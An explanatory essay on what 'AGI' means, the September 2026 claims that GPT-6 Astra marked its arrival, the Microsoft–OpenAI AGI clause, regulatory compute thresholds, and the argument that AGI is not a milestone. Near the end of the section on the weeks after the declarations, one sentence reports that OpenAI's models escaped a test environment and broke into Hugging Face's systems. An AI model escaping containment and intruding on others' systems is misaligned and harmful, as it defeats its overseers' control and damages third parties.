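# What would change if artificial general intelligence arrived, and whether the arrival matters

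## What people mean by the arrival of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess engine that beats every human player but can do nothing else. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they aim to build AGI, and there is a large literature on how it would affect jobs, growth and government.

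In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The omission matters because AGI is a fact about the economy under some definitions, and a way of learning or a level of performance on tests under others.

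### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security by the researcher Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace a human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", as quoted in *AGI*, a short overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

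The term that spread had a separate origin. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but used it, and learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The word "general" alluded to the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests aim to measure. Goertzel concedes that the word is too strong, since no real intelligence is totally general.

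Goertzel's early definition, quoted in a history of the term in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, required some self-understanding and self-control, plus the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built, but it did not require the machine to outperform anyone. He still calls the human level "an arbitrary point", according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Most later definitions set the bar at the human level anyway, and they differ over which humans and which tasks.

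### Three families of definition

*AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, sorts definitions of AGI by whether they are based on a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled settings.

**Effect on the world.** The best-known definition based on effects is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cruder versions set a numerical threshold. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly set it at $100 billion in profits, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed 10% economic growth. These definitions appeal because most people asking about AGI want to know about its effects. But profit is a poor sign of generality. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that a narrow technology such as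 the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, calls the economic criteria "fundamentally misguided" for similar reasons.

**Inner workings, or ways of learning.** Gubrud's comparison with the brain belongs here, and so does the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a programmed computer that literally has a mind. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine earlier definitions, sets such criteria aside because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. Definitions based on learning have fared better. For ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, an AGI must be able to learn every skill that people can, at least as efficiently as they do. A system that already knew a great deal but needed a million examples to learn a new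 game would not qualify. In Musser's article, Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, criticizes current models on these grounds, saying that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first.

**Performance on tests** is the basis of the largest family of definitions, and DeepMind's levels of AGI are the most cited example. Morris and colleagues rate a system on its generality (the range of tasks it can do) and its performance (how well it does them compared with people). An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled human, or somewhat better, over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" AGI the 90th, and an "Exceptional" AGI the 99th. Superintelligence, the top level, outperforms everyone.

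The comparison group includes only people with the relevant basic skills. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Todd defends that choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026. Models could by then win gold at the mathematics Olympiad, which most people cannot, but nobody hires randomly selected people to do specialised jobs.

DeepMind's levels also show how far apart the other definitions are. Morris and colleagues think "Competent" fits most earlier ideas of AGI, but they match the definition in OpenAI's charter to "Exceptional", two levels higher. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI because they could attempt almost any task that could be put into words. Morris and colleagues place that definition, and those chatbots, at "Emerging", three levels below the charter's.

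Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace the vague phrase "most cognitive tasks" with a list. They define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human intelligence, and gave each a tenth of the marks. The list includes knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, as well as less obvious abilities such as auditory processing and speed. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against trusting the total, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that badly limited its use. They also admit that equal weighting is a choice, and a different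 weighting would change how close a system appears to be to AGI.

Legg has since proposed a lower bar, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including devising a new scientific theory, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

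Almost all recent definitions of AGI leave out physical work, which older ones included. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and get into a fight. Under the newer definitions, a system could count as AGI even if every plumber and nurse kept working as before.

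### Capability, declaration, adoption and social change

People who speak of AGI arriving often treat four events as one: a system becomes capable of the tasks in some definition of AGI, someone declares that this has happened, firms adopt the system for actual work, and society changes as a result. Years may pass between one event and the next, and some may never happen.

A company can have a capable system without showing it to the public or declaring that AGI has arrived. It can also declare AGI too early. AI Snake Oil argues that companies have enormous incentives to call some near-future system AGI, because part of their valuation may rest on having promised it. Adoption takes longer than developing the capability or declaring it, because people have to build products, retrain staff, reorganise firms and settle the legal questions. This took decades for electricity and computing. The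 later effects on wages, taxes or elections depend on choices that the AI system's properties don't determine.

Strictly speaking, arrival is the capability event, when some system first meets a stated definition. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind insist on that reading. They want a demonstration that a system can do the tasks to be enough, because requiring real use would make AGI depend on laws and customs unrelated to the technology. On their reading, AGI could arrive inside one laboratory without immediately changing anything outside it. OpenAI's charter is harder to read this way. AI Snake Oil gives the example of medical research, where whether an AI outperforms a human depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they should not and will not do. On the charter's definition, much of the social change would have to come before AGI or at the same time.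 The AI Snake Oil essay also argues that no definition can mark a meaningful threshold, which is a larger claim and does not follow from the four events being distinct.

### Transformative AI and superintelligence

*Transformative AI* can be confused with AGI. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, coined the term for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on the AI's effects rather than its abilities, so an AI that was superb at scientific research and hopeless at everything else might qualify without being general. AGI might also exist but transform very little because it was not widely adopted.

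*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. It could be far more capable than AGI. AI Futures, a forecasting group whose definitions Todd lists, requires a superintelligence to exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. This confusion affects forecasts, because someone who expects AGI to cure most diseases within a few years may be thinking of a superintelligence, while a sceptic may be picturing software that can do a competent office worker's job.

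Hendrycks and colleagues add a category, "replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Predictions that human labour will become obsolete are about this kind of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that some such systems could come before AGI and others after.

### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. A week later the AGI Society published its comparison of the model with the tests researchers had proposed over the years. The society began by noting that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Astra's results varied widely. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks at a command line, and 41.4% on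 AutomationBench.

Astra itself had no result on several classic tests. The comparison table lists "Prior GPT evidence" for both Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. The Society also cautions against crediting Astra with the work of other OpenAI models. At about the same time, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, but OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra's role was to formalise and verify it.

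The result that most strengthened the AGI claim came from ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal and work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference between the runs was the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

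In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The other harness used OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long conversations. With those features on, scores varied little with reasoning effort, from 96.7% with none to 99.9% at a high setting. In the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

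The conclusion in the title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) seems too strong. The adapted harness supplied no rules or solutions. It let Astra keep what it had already worked out, and the people who set the human baseline kept their memories too. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and Astra fell well short of that. By November 2026, the successor model GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

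Efficiency is the more interesting finding, given how ARC Prize defines AGI. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. Astra, with the adapted harness, needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. So it matched people at learning these games. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the world mostly lacks. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, doubts that there will ever be a single test for something general.

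How Astra fares therefore depends on the definition:

- **OpenAI's charter:** not shown. A percentage of benchmark tasks completed does not say whether the model outperforms the people who do such work for a living, let alone most work.
- **DeepMind's "Competent AGI":** open, since the standard set of tasks that Morris and colleagues called for does not exist. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says Astra meets the consultancy's own definition of competent AGI, published 13 months earlier.
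- **Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities:** their published scores stop at GPT-5. The entry to watch is long-term memory, and a harness that preserves reasoning within one game is not evidence of it.
- **Generality alone:** passed, though on this view earlier chatbots had passed by 2023.

Legg's minimal AGI is the easiest of these human-level definitions to meet. In late November 2026, nearly three months after Astra's release, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at about 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He evidently did not think Astra had met the definition.

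## What happened when companies said AGI had arrived

A declaration of AGI can have effects whether or not the system meets any definition. It might move share prices or lead a regulator to intervene, and for several years it could have ended much of Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's technology. The declarations of September 2026 had almost no documented effect, partly because Microsoft and OpenAI had rewritten their contract four months earlier.

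### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman spoke at a press briefing on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra. He said "I think it might be about this model" when discussing whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, and he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

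It is less clear whether OpenAI itself was claiming that AGI had arrived. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and cites the charter's definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) says that OpenAI isn't officially calling the model AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, a different standard from the charter's. When Brockman was asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes that exchange from The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

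Brockman was no more definite about the date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the release, he said "we're into the AGI era now" but added that the decisive model might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way. When the interviewer suggested that a real AGI would keep learning after its training, Brockman answered that the question is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt. This was the closest he came to a definition, and he gave no test for it. He considered it a detail whether the system adapts by changing its weights (the numbers set in training) or by writing notes to itself.

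Huang's statement came three days later, in a post on X. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more were coming (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He had already declared AGI's arrival once that year, in March, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he has a financial interest in the claim, since Nvidia sells GPUs.

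Eleven days before the post, Huang had said that milestones such as AGI were "kind of senseless at this point". In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, an analyst asked whether AGI and self-improving AI would raise demand for chips. Huang said that demand would rise further, mainly because companies would run huge numbers of AI agents around the clock. He imagined Nvidia, which has about 40,000 employees, with 400,000 agents, or 4 million. He said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", but that what mattered to the industry was that AI now did useful work, that its output was profitable, and that more compute would produce more profit.

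Reports turned this into the claim that AGI does not matter, a fair paraphrase taken from the headline of TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. But "AGI for many tasks" is a strange phrase because the usual definitions require most or all tasks. If Huang meant that AI matches people at a long list of things, he was describing what most researchers would call very capable AI, and both of his statements can be true in that sense. That sense is much weaker than what most readers would take "AGI has arrived" to mean.

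### Who disputed it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had already criticised economic definitions of AGI, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had set out in a bet. According to the AGI Society, the two would count success on at least eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality.

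Forrester objects to this as well. It says Marcus had helped develop a published definition of AGI and then switched to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The complaint has some merit, because if critics raise the bar whenever a model approaches it, we learn as little from their denials as from the companies' announcements. But anyone who announces that AGI has arrived has to say what they mean by it, and Huang had not done so.

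Another objection came from an expert quoted in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian computing society ACS, who said that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She argued that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark, but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a fundamentally different category of intelligence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was hardly more enthusiastic about the term. According to the same article, he had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, though he also said it was "sort of" here, or close. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) had already reported in August 2025 that Altman no longer found the term useful, only months after he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

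Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, argues that the term "AGI" helps OpenAI attract investment, sell to businesses and recruit staff. None of these uses requires a definition, and a precise one might hinder them. But a contract that refers to AGI needs a definition, because someone eventually has to decide whether its conditions have been met.

### The contract that depended on AGI

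Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI needed money for compute but did not want to become an ordinary product company, so it offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI handing its investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye", and going back to benefiting humanity.

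It was hard to know when AGI had arrived, because the charter's definition provides no way to measure it and no judge to decide. The two sides also had opposite interests, because an early finding of AGI would free OpenAI and a late one would protect Microsoft.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. This is a poor definition of AGI but makes more sense as a commercial term, since it would have stopped OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before it could pay what it owed. The two companies could still have disagreed about whether a system met the test, because they would have had to forecast the profits it could generate.

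In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would use. If the panel confirmed AGI, the consequences would be smaller than under the original clause. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even for models built after AGI, but it would lose exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

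The October agreement also included a more measurable test, based on training compute. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute limits. OpenAI said these limits were significantly above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

The panel arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it remained the same. On 27 April, they announced another amendment. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and does not mention AGI. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that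 the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

| Right | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through other clouds | API access only on Microsoft's Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud provider |
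| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

### Why the companies chose dates

The companies said they wanted certainty and greater predictability. Under the October terms, a large stream of payments could have stopped if a panel decided that AI had met a disputed definition of AGI. Nobody could say whether that would happen in 2026 or never. An investor trying to value either company would have had to guess how AI would progress and how the panel would judge it. The new terms set a date and a cap instead, so investors no longer have to make either guess.

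OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026), Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, said the amendment put OpenAI "on a strong path forward" to a public offering and removed barriers from the original partnership. He thought it helped Microsoft too, as the company was trying to depend less on OpenAI and was working with rivals such as Anthropic.

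Microsoft immediately lost the exclusivity it would otherwise have kept until AGI. OpenAI could now sell through Amazon, Google and others, and there was an upper limit on what it owed Microsoft. In return, its payments to Microsoft could no longer end early because of a technical advance, so OpenAI gave up the chance to escape them by declaring AGI.

The amendment also reduced the legal risk of talking about AGI. On 3 September, Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Had the October terms still applied, lawyers would have had to ask whether his remark counted as a declaration by OpenAI. If it did, the panel would have had a case to decide, with Microsoft's revenue share at stake.

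Amazon's agreement to invest $50 billion in OpenAI may be one other contract of this kind. While the terms were still being negotiated, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters summary of a report that $35 billion of the money could depend on a public offering or an AGI milestone. OpenAI announced only that the $35 billion will follow when certain conditions are met. GeekWire later found two triggers in the filings, a public offering and a "Mandatory Funding Event", which would oblige Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days. The public version of the filing omits the definition of that event. The definition could refer to AGI, but it could equally refer to revenue or computing capacity, and Altman has denied the reported AGI trigger.

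### What laws and safety rules use instead

By choosing measurable triggers, lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem that Microsoft and OpenAI ran into. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Neither law's duties depend on whether a model is AGI.

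By a rough calculation, Astra's training run would have passed the European compute threshold in a little over a day and the Californian one in about twelve days. OpenAI has not published the total training compute, but it says it used more than 100,000 chips, and the estimate assumes that each managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for that generation. Any legal duties tied to those thresholds applied to Astra regardless of what Brockman called it. The weakness of compute thresholds is that they measure what went into a model, so a developer who finds a more efficient method can build an equally dangerous model without reaching them.

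Safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies say how they will handle dangerous models, try to measure the danger directly. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Fried describes this level as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed the release to add safety testing and limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Astra supposedly crossed two thresholds in the same week, AGI and the critical level, but only the critical level, which had a written definition, changed what customers could do.

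Government review did not depend on a claim of AGI either. Brockman told reporters that the US government had examined Astra and requested no changes. Constantin points out that this review is voluntary and explicitly carries no power to approve models in advance. In Europe, the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Announcing AGI would therefore not change the rules or procedures that a company faces in either place.

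OpenAI's charter contains a promise that does depend on AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Willison found that the text had not changed since at least March 2019.

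This promise applies when a rival is ahead, so OpenAI's own declaration does not trigger it. Taken literally, Brockman's claim would make the promise obsolete, since nobody can reach AGI before OpenAI if OpenAI already has it. The trigger would also be hard to apply to a rival. Legg gives minimal AGI better than even odds within two years, but minimal AGI is a lower bar than the charter's, and as reported he names no particular project. OpenAI would also have to decide that the leading project shared its values. The charter does not give anyone outside OpenAI the job of judging whether these conditions are met.

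On 29 September 2026, an executive order told US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" where they had said AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The legal definition stayed the same, so an ordinary spam filter can count as Super Intelligence in official American usage. An official announcement of progress in Super Intelligence may refer to such ordinary software or to superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

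### The weeks after the declarations

The events of September 2026 give some evidence about the effects of declaring AGI, but very little about the effects of AGI itself. Astra would have had the same abilities if Brockman had said nothing, and by most definitions it was not clearly AGI. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying subscribers to follow over the next few days, so few firms had time to reorganise their work around it. Even a large reaction would have been hard to attribute to the declaration, because it came on the same day as the release and in a week when Anthropic, Meta and Google updated their own models.

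Financial markets showed no obvious reaction, though the evidence is thin. Huang posted on a Sunday, and US markets were closed the next day for a holiday. *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026) appears with undated closing prices that show the S&P 500 down 0.10% and the Nasdaq 100 up 0.24%. If those prices are from the previous Friday, they came after Brockman's briefing but before Huang's post, so they could reflect only the first declaration. Nobody appears to have published a careful study comparing AI companies' shares with the rest of the market on each day.

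In August, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, against the $92.2 billion that analysts expected, and forecast growth of 70% for its next financial year, against an expected 44%. Its shares first slipped and then rose by more than 5% in after-hours trading while executives discussed the results on the earnings call, according to Fortune (2026). On the same call, Huang described AGI milestones as senseless. One evening of trading cannot prove much, but the revenue forecast gave investors an obvious reason to buy, while the claim that AGI had arrived included no comparable figure.

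The closest thing to a government response came on 29 September, when AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump. These cover AI generally and do not depend on anyone reaching AGI. Brockman and Huang's claims probably did not prompt them, because concern about the pace of AI had been growing since July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

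Franzen thought the practical news for customers was that Astra could operate ordinary software much as a person does, moving between browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs without a special connection to each. A business could test that claim on its own work and decide whether to pay for Astra, but the AGI label added nothing else it could test. Siegler thought the declaration flippant and noted that his computer still could not arrange to get his mother home from the airport. He predicted that nothing would change overnight and that such announcements would not calm the growing backlash against AI.

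## The argument that the arrival of AGI would change little

Sixteen months before Brockman and Huang made their declarations, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that such declarations would have no practical consequences. "AGI is not a milestone" appeared in May 2025 in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had recently released its o3 model, which some commentators were already calling AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the usual sceptical reply, that nobody agrees on what AGI means, but thought it beside the point. They suggested that if AGI were as momentous as people say, it should be obvious when someone has built it.

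### The premises

Their argument has five premises:

1. No observable line separates AI that is not yet AGI from AI that is. Capabilities grow by degrees, and no particular level has special significance.
2. AI changes the economy through adoption, not through capability alone.
3. Adoption takes decades, and meanwhile people move to tasks that machines don't yet do.
4. The danger from an AI system depends on the power people give it, and people can withhold power from even a very capable system.
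5. AGI does not imply that superintelligence will follow soon. Limits on data, computing and money would slow AI research even if AI did much of it.

They conclude that a declaration of AGI, whatever the definition, calls for no action from businesses, policymakers or AI developers.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario) disputes that adoption will be slow, that the speed of AI progress is limited, and that a system with the wrong aims can be controlled. Those disputes depend on evidence about how firms, governments and laboratories behave. The premise that no observable line marks the arrival of AGI, and the step from that premise to "no action", concern the idea of AGI itself.

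Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first nuclear explosion made it clear to everyone who watched that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and the bomb's use then contributed to a quick end to the war and changed world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be neither as unmistakable nor as immediate in its effects, though many people expect it to be both. They add that the people running a "Manhattan Project for AGI", which some have urged the US government to start, could not know when they had finished or how much more they needed to spend.

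The contrast between AGI and the nuclear bomb supports this argument less than its proponents suggest. Whether a nuclear chain reaction keeps going depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. That number can rise smoothly from 0.9 to 1.1, but the reaction dies out below 1 and grows above it. A gradual increase can therefore produce an abrupt change in behaviour, and the contrast does not rule out a similar threshold for AI.

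### Why each family of definitions fails them

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that each of the three families of definition sets a bar that is either too high or too low.

They have some sympathy for definitions based on effects, because they study effects. If AI outperformed people at most economically valuable work, they say, it would unquestionably matter. But such a definition describes the state of the world, including how far firms and institutions have adapted to AI, so they call it a "category error" to test in the laboratory whether a system meets it. We would learn the answer only after AI had been slowly adopted, which would be too late for the label to serve as a warning.

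Definitions based on inner workings are hard to apply because researchers can't easily observe whether a system understands or plans as people do. Whenever they choose some behaviour as a proxy, engineers build a system that shows the behaviour without the inner quality. Because AI is superhuman at some things and worse than a toddler at others, its main effects will probably come long before it resembles a person in every respect, and anyone waiting for full resemblance would miss them.

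Tests are easy to apply, but they are too easy to pass because developers improve their systems until they beat the benchmark, and the result may be of little use outside it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents from AI 2027 thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best people on nearly all the benchmarks then in use, even ARC-AGI-3. Narayanan and Kapoor said that even this would not show that AI could replace anyone at work, so Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not contradict their view.

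These objections show that no current definition is both testable in advance and closely tied to effects, but not that no important line exists. Disagreement over whether AGI has already arrived does, however, support the objections to the term itself. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, points to serious people who said AGI had been achieved in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. If people could recognise AGI when they saw it, these people, who were looking at much the same models, should have agreed by now.

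Narayanan and Kapoor have a plausible explanation for the disagreement. Turning a general ability into a useful product takes separate work in each field, and some fields need far more of it than others. The same new model can therefore look like AGI to someone thinking of programming but not to someone thinking of travel booking.

### No date, no jump, no difference

"AGI is not a milestone" can sound like a promise that nothing much will happen. It is worth separating three claims:

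- **No exact date:** nobody could name the day on which AGI arrived.
- **No sudden change:** the effects would build up gradually, without a short period in which they jump.
- **No large change:** even after all the effects had come, society would look much as it does now.

People move from the first to the other two, and an old puzzle, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, shows what goes wrong. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, since a single grain can't make the difference. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. Each step seems fine, but the conclusion is absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most philosophers who work on vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about where. Some think there is a sharp boundary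 that nobody can discover. Others think there is a middle range in which "heap" neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply, but both views allow that heaps exist.

The same argument can be made about AI. The chatbots of 2020 were not AGI, and no single improvement, such as one more point on a test, turns a system that isn't AGI into one that is, so no series of improvements ever will. Anyone who rejects the conclusion about wheat has to reject this one too. A version about effects fails in the same way. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's example of a dieter who doesn't care about the weight that one chocolate will add. The dieter is right about each chocolate, but is wrong to apply the same reasoning to the whole box.

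Even if the term "AGI" is too vague for its arrival to have an exact date, the arrival could still bring a large change, and a sudden one. "Heap" is vague in the same way, since no particular grain turns a pile of sand into a heap. This is true whether someone builds the heap one grain at a time over a year or a truck tips it out in three seconds, but the truck's heap still appears suddenly.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared reaching AGI with driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The region has no agreed boundary, and Californians argue over whether it includes Santa Cruz. A driver from Chicago cannot say exactly where she entered it, but she has still arrived, and her surroundings are quite different. How long the journey took depended on how fast she drove.

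AGI differs from a heap in one way that helps Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The heap puzzle needs a single scale, such as the number of grains, but AI progress has many. A model can be far along in mathematics and have almost no long-term memory, so two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about which of two models is closer to AGI. Toner thinks this unevenness ruined the term. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, the various definitions might all have been met at about the same time, and their differences would hardly have mattered. Instead, years may separate them. This makes the range of borderline cases much wider for AGI than for an ordinary vague word, but it doesn't show what would change once AI was clearly past that range.

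A word's vagueness becomes a practical problem when consequences depend on whether the word applies. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2016) imagines a local council that charges a man with dumping a heap of sand. If he denies that it is a heap, a large fine may depend on what "heap" means. Much more money depended on the meaning of "AGI" in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Which of these Narayanan and Kapoor believe

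They hold that AGI's arrival would have no exact date, and allow only that people might be able to say in retrospect that some system was AGI.

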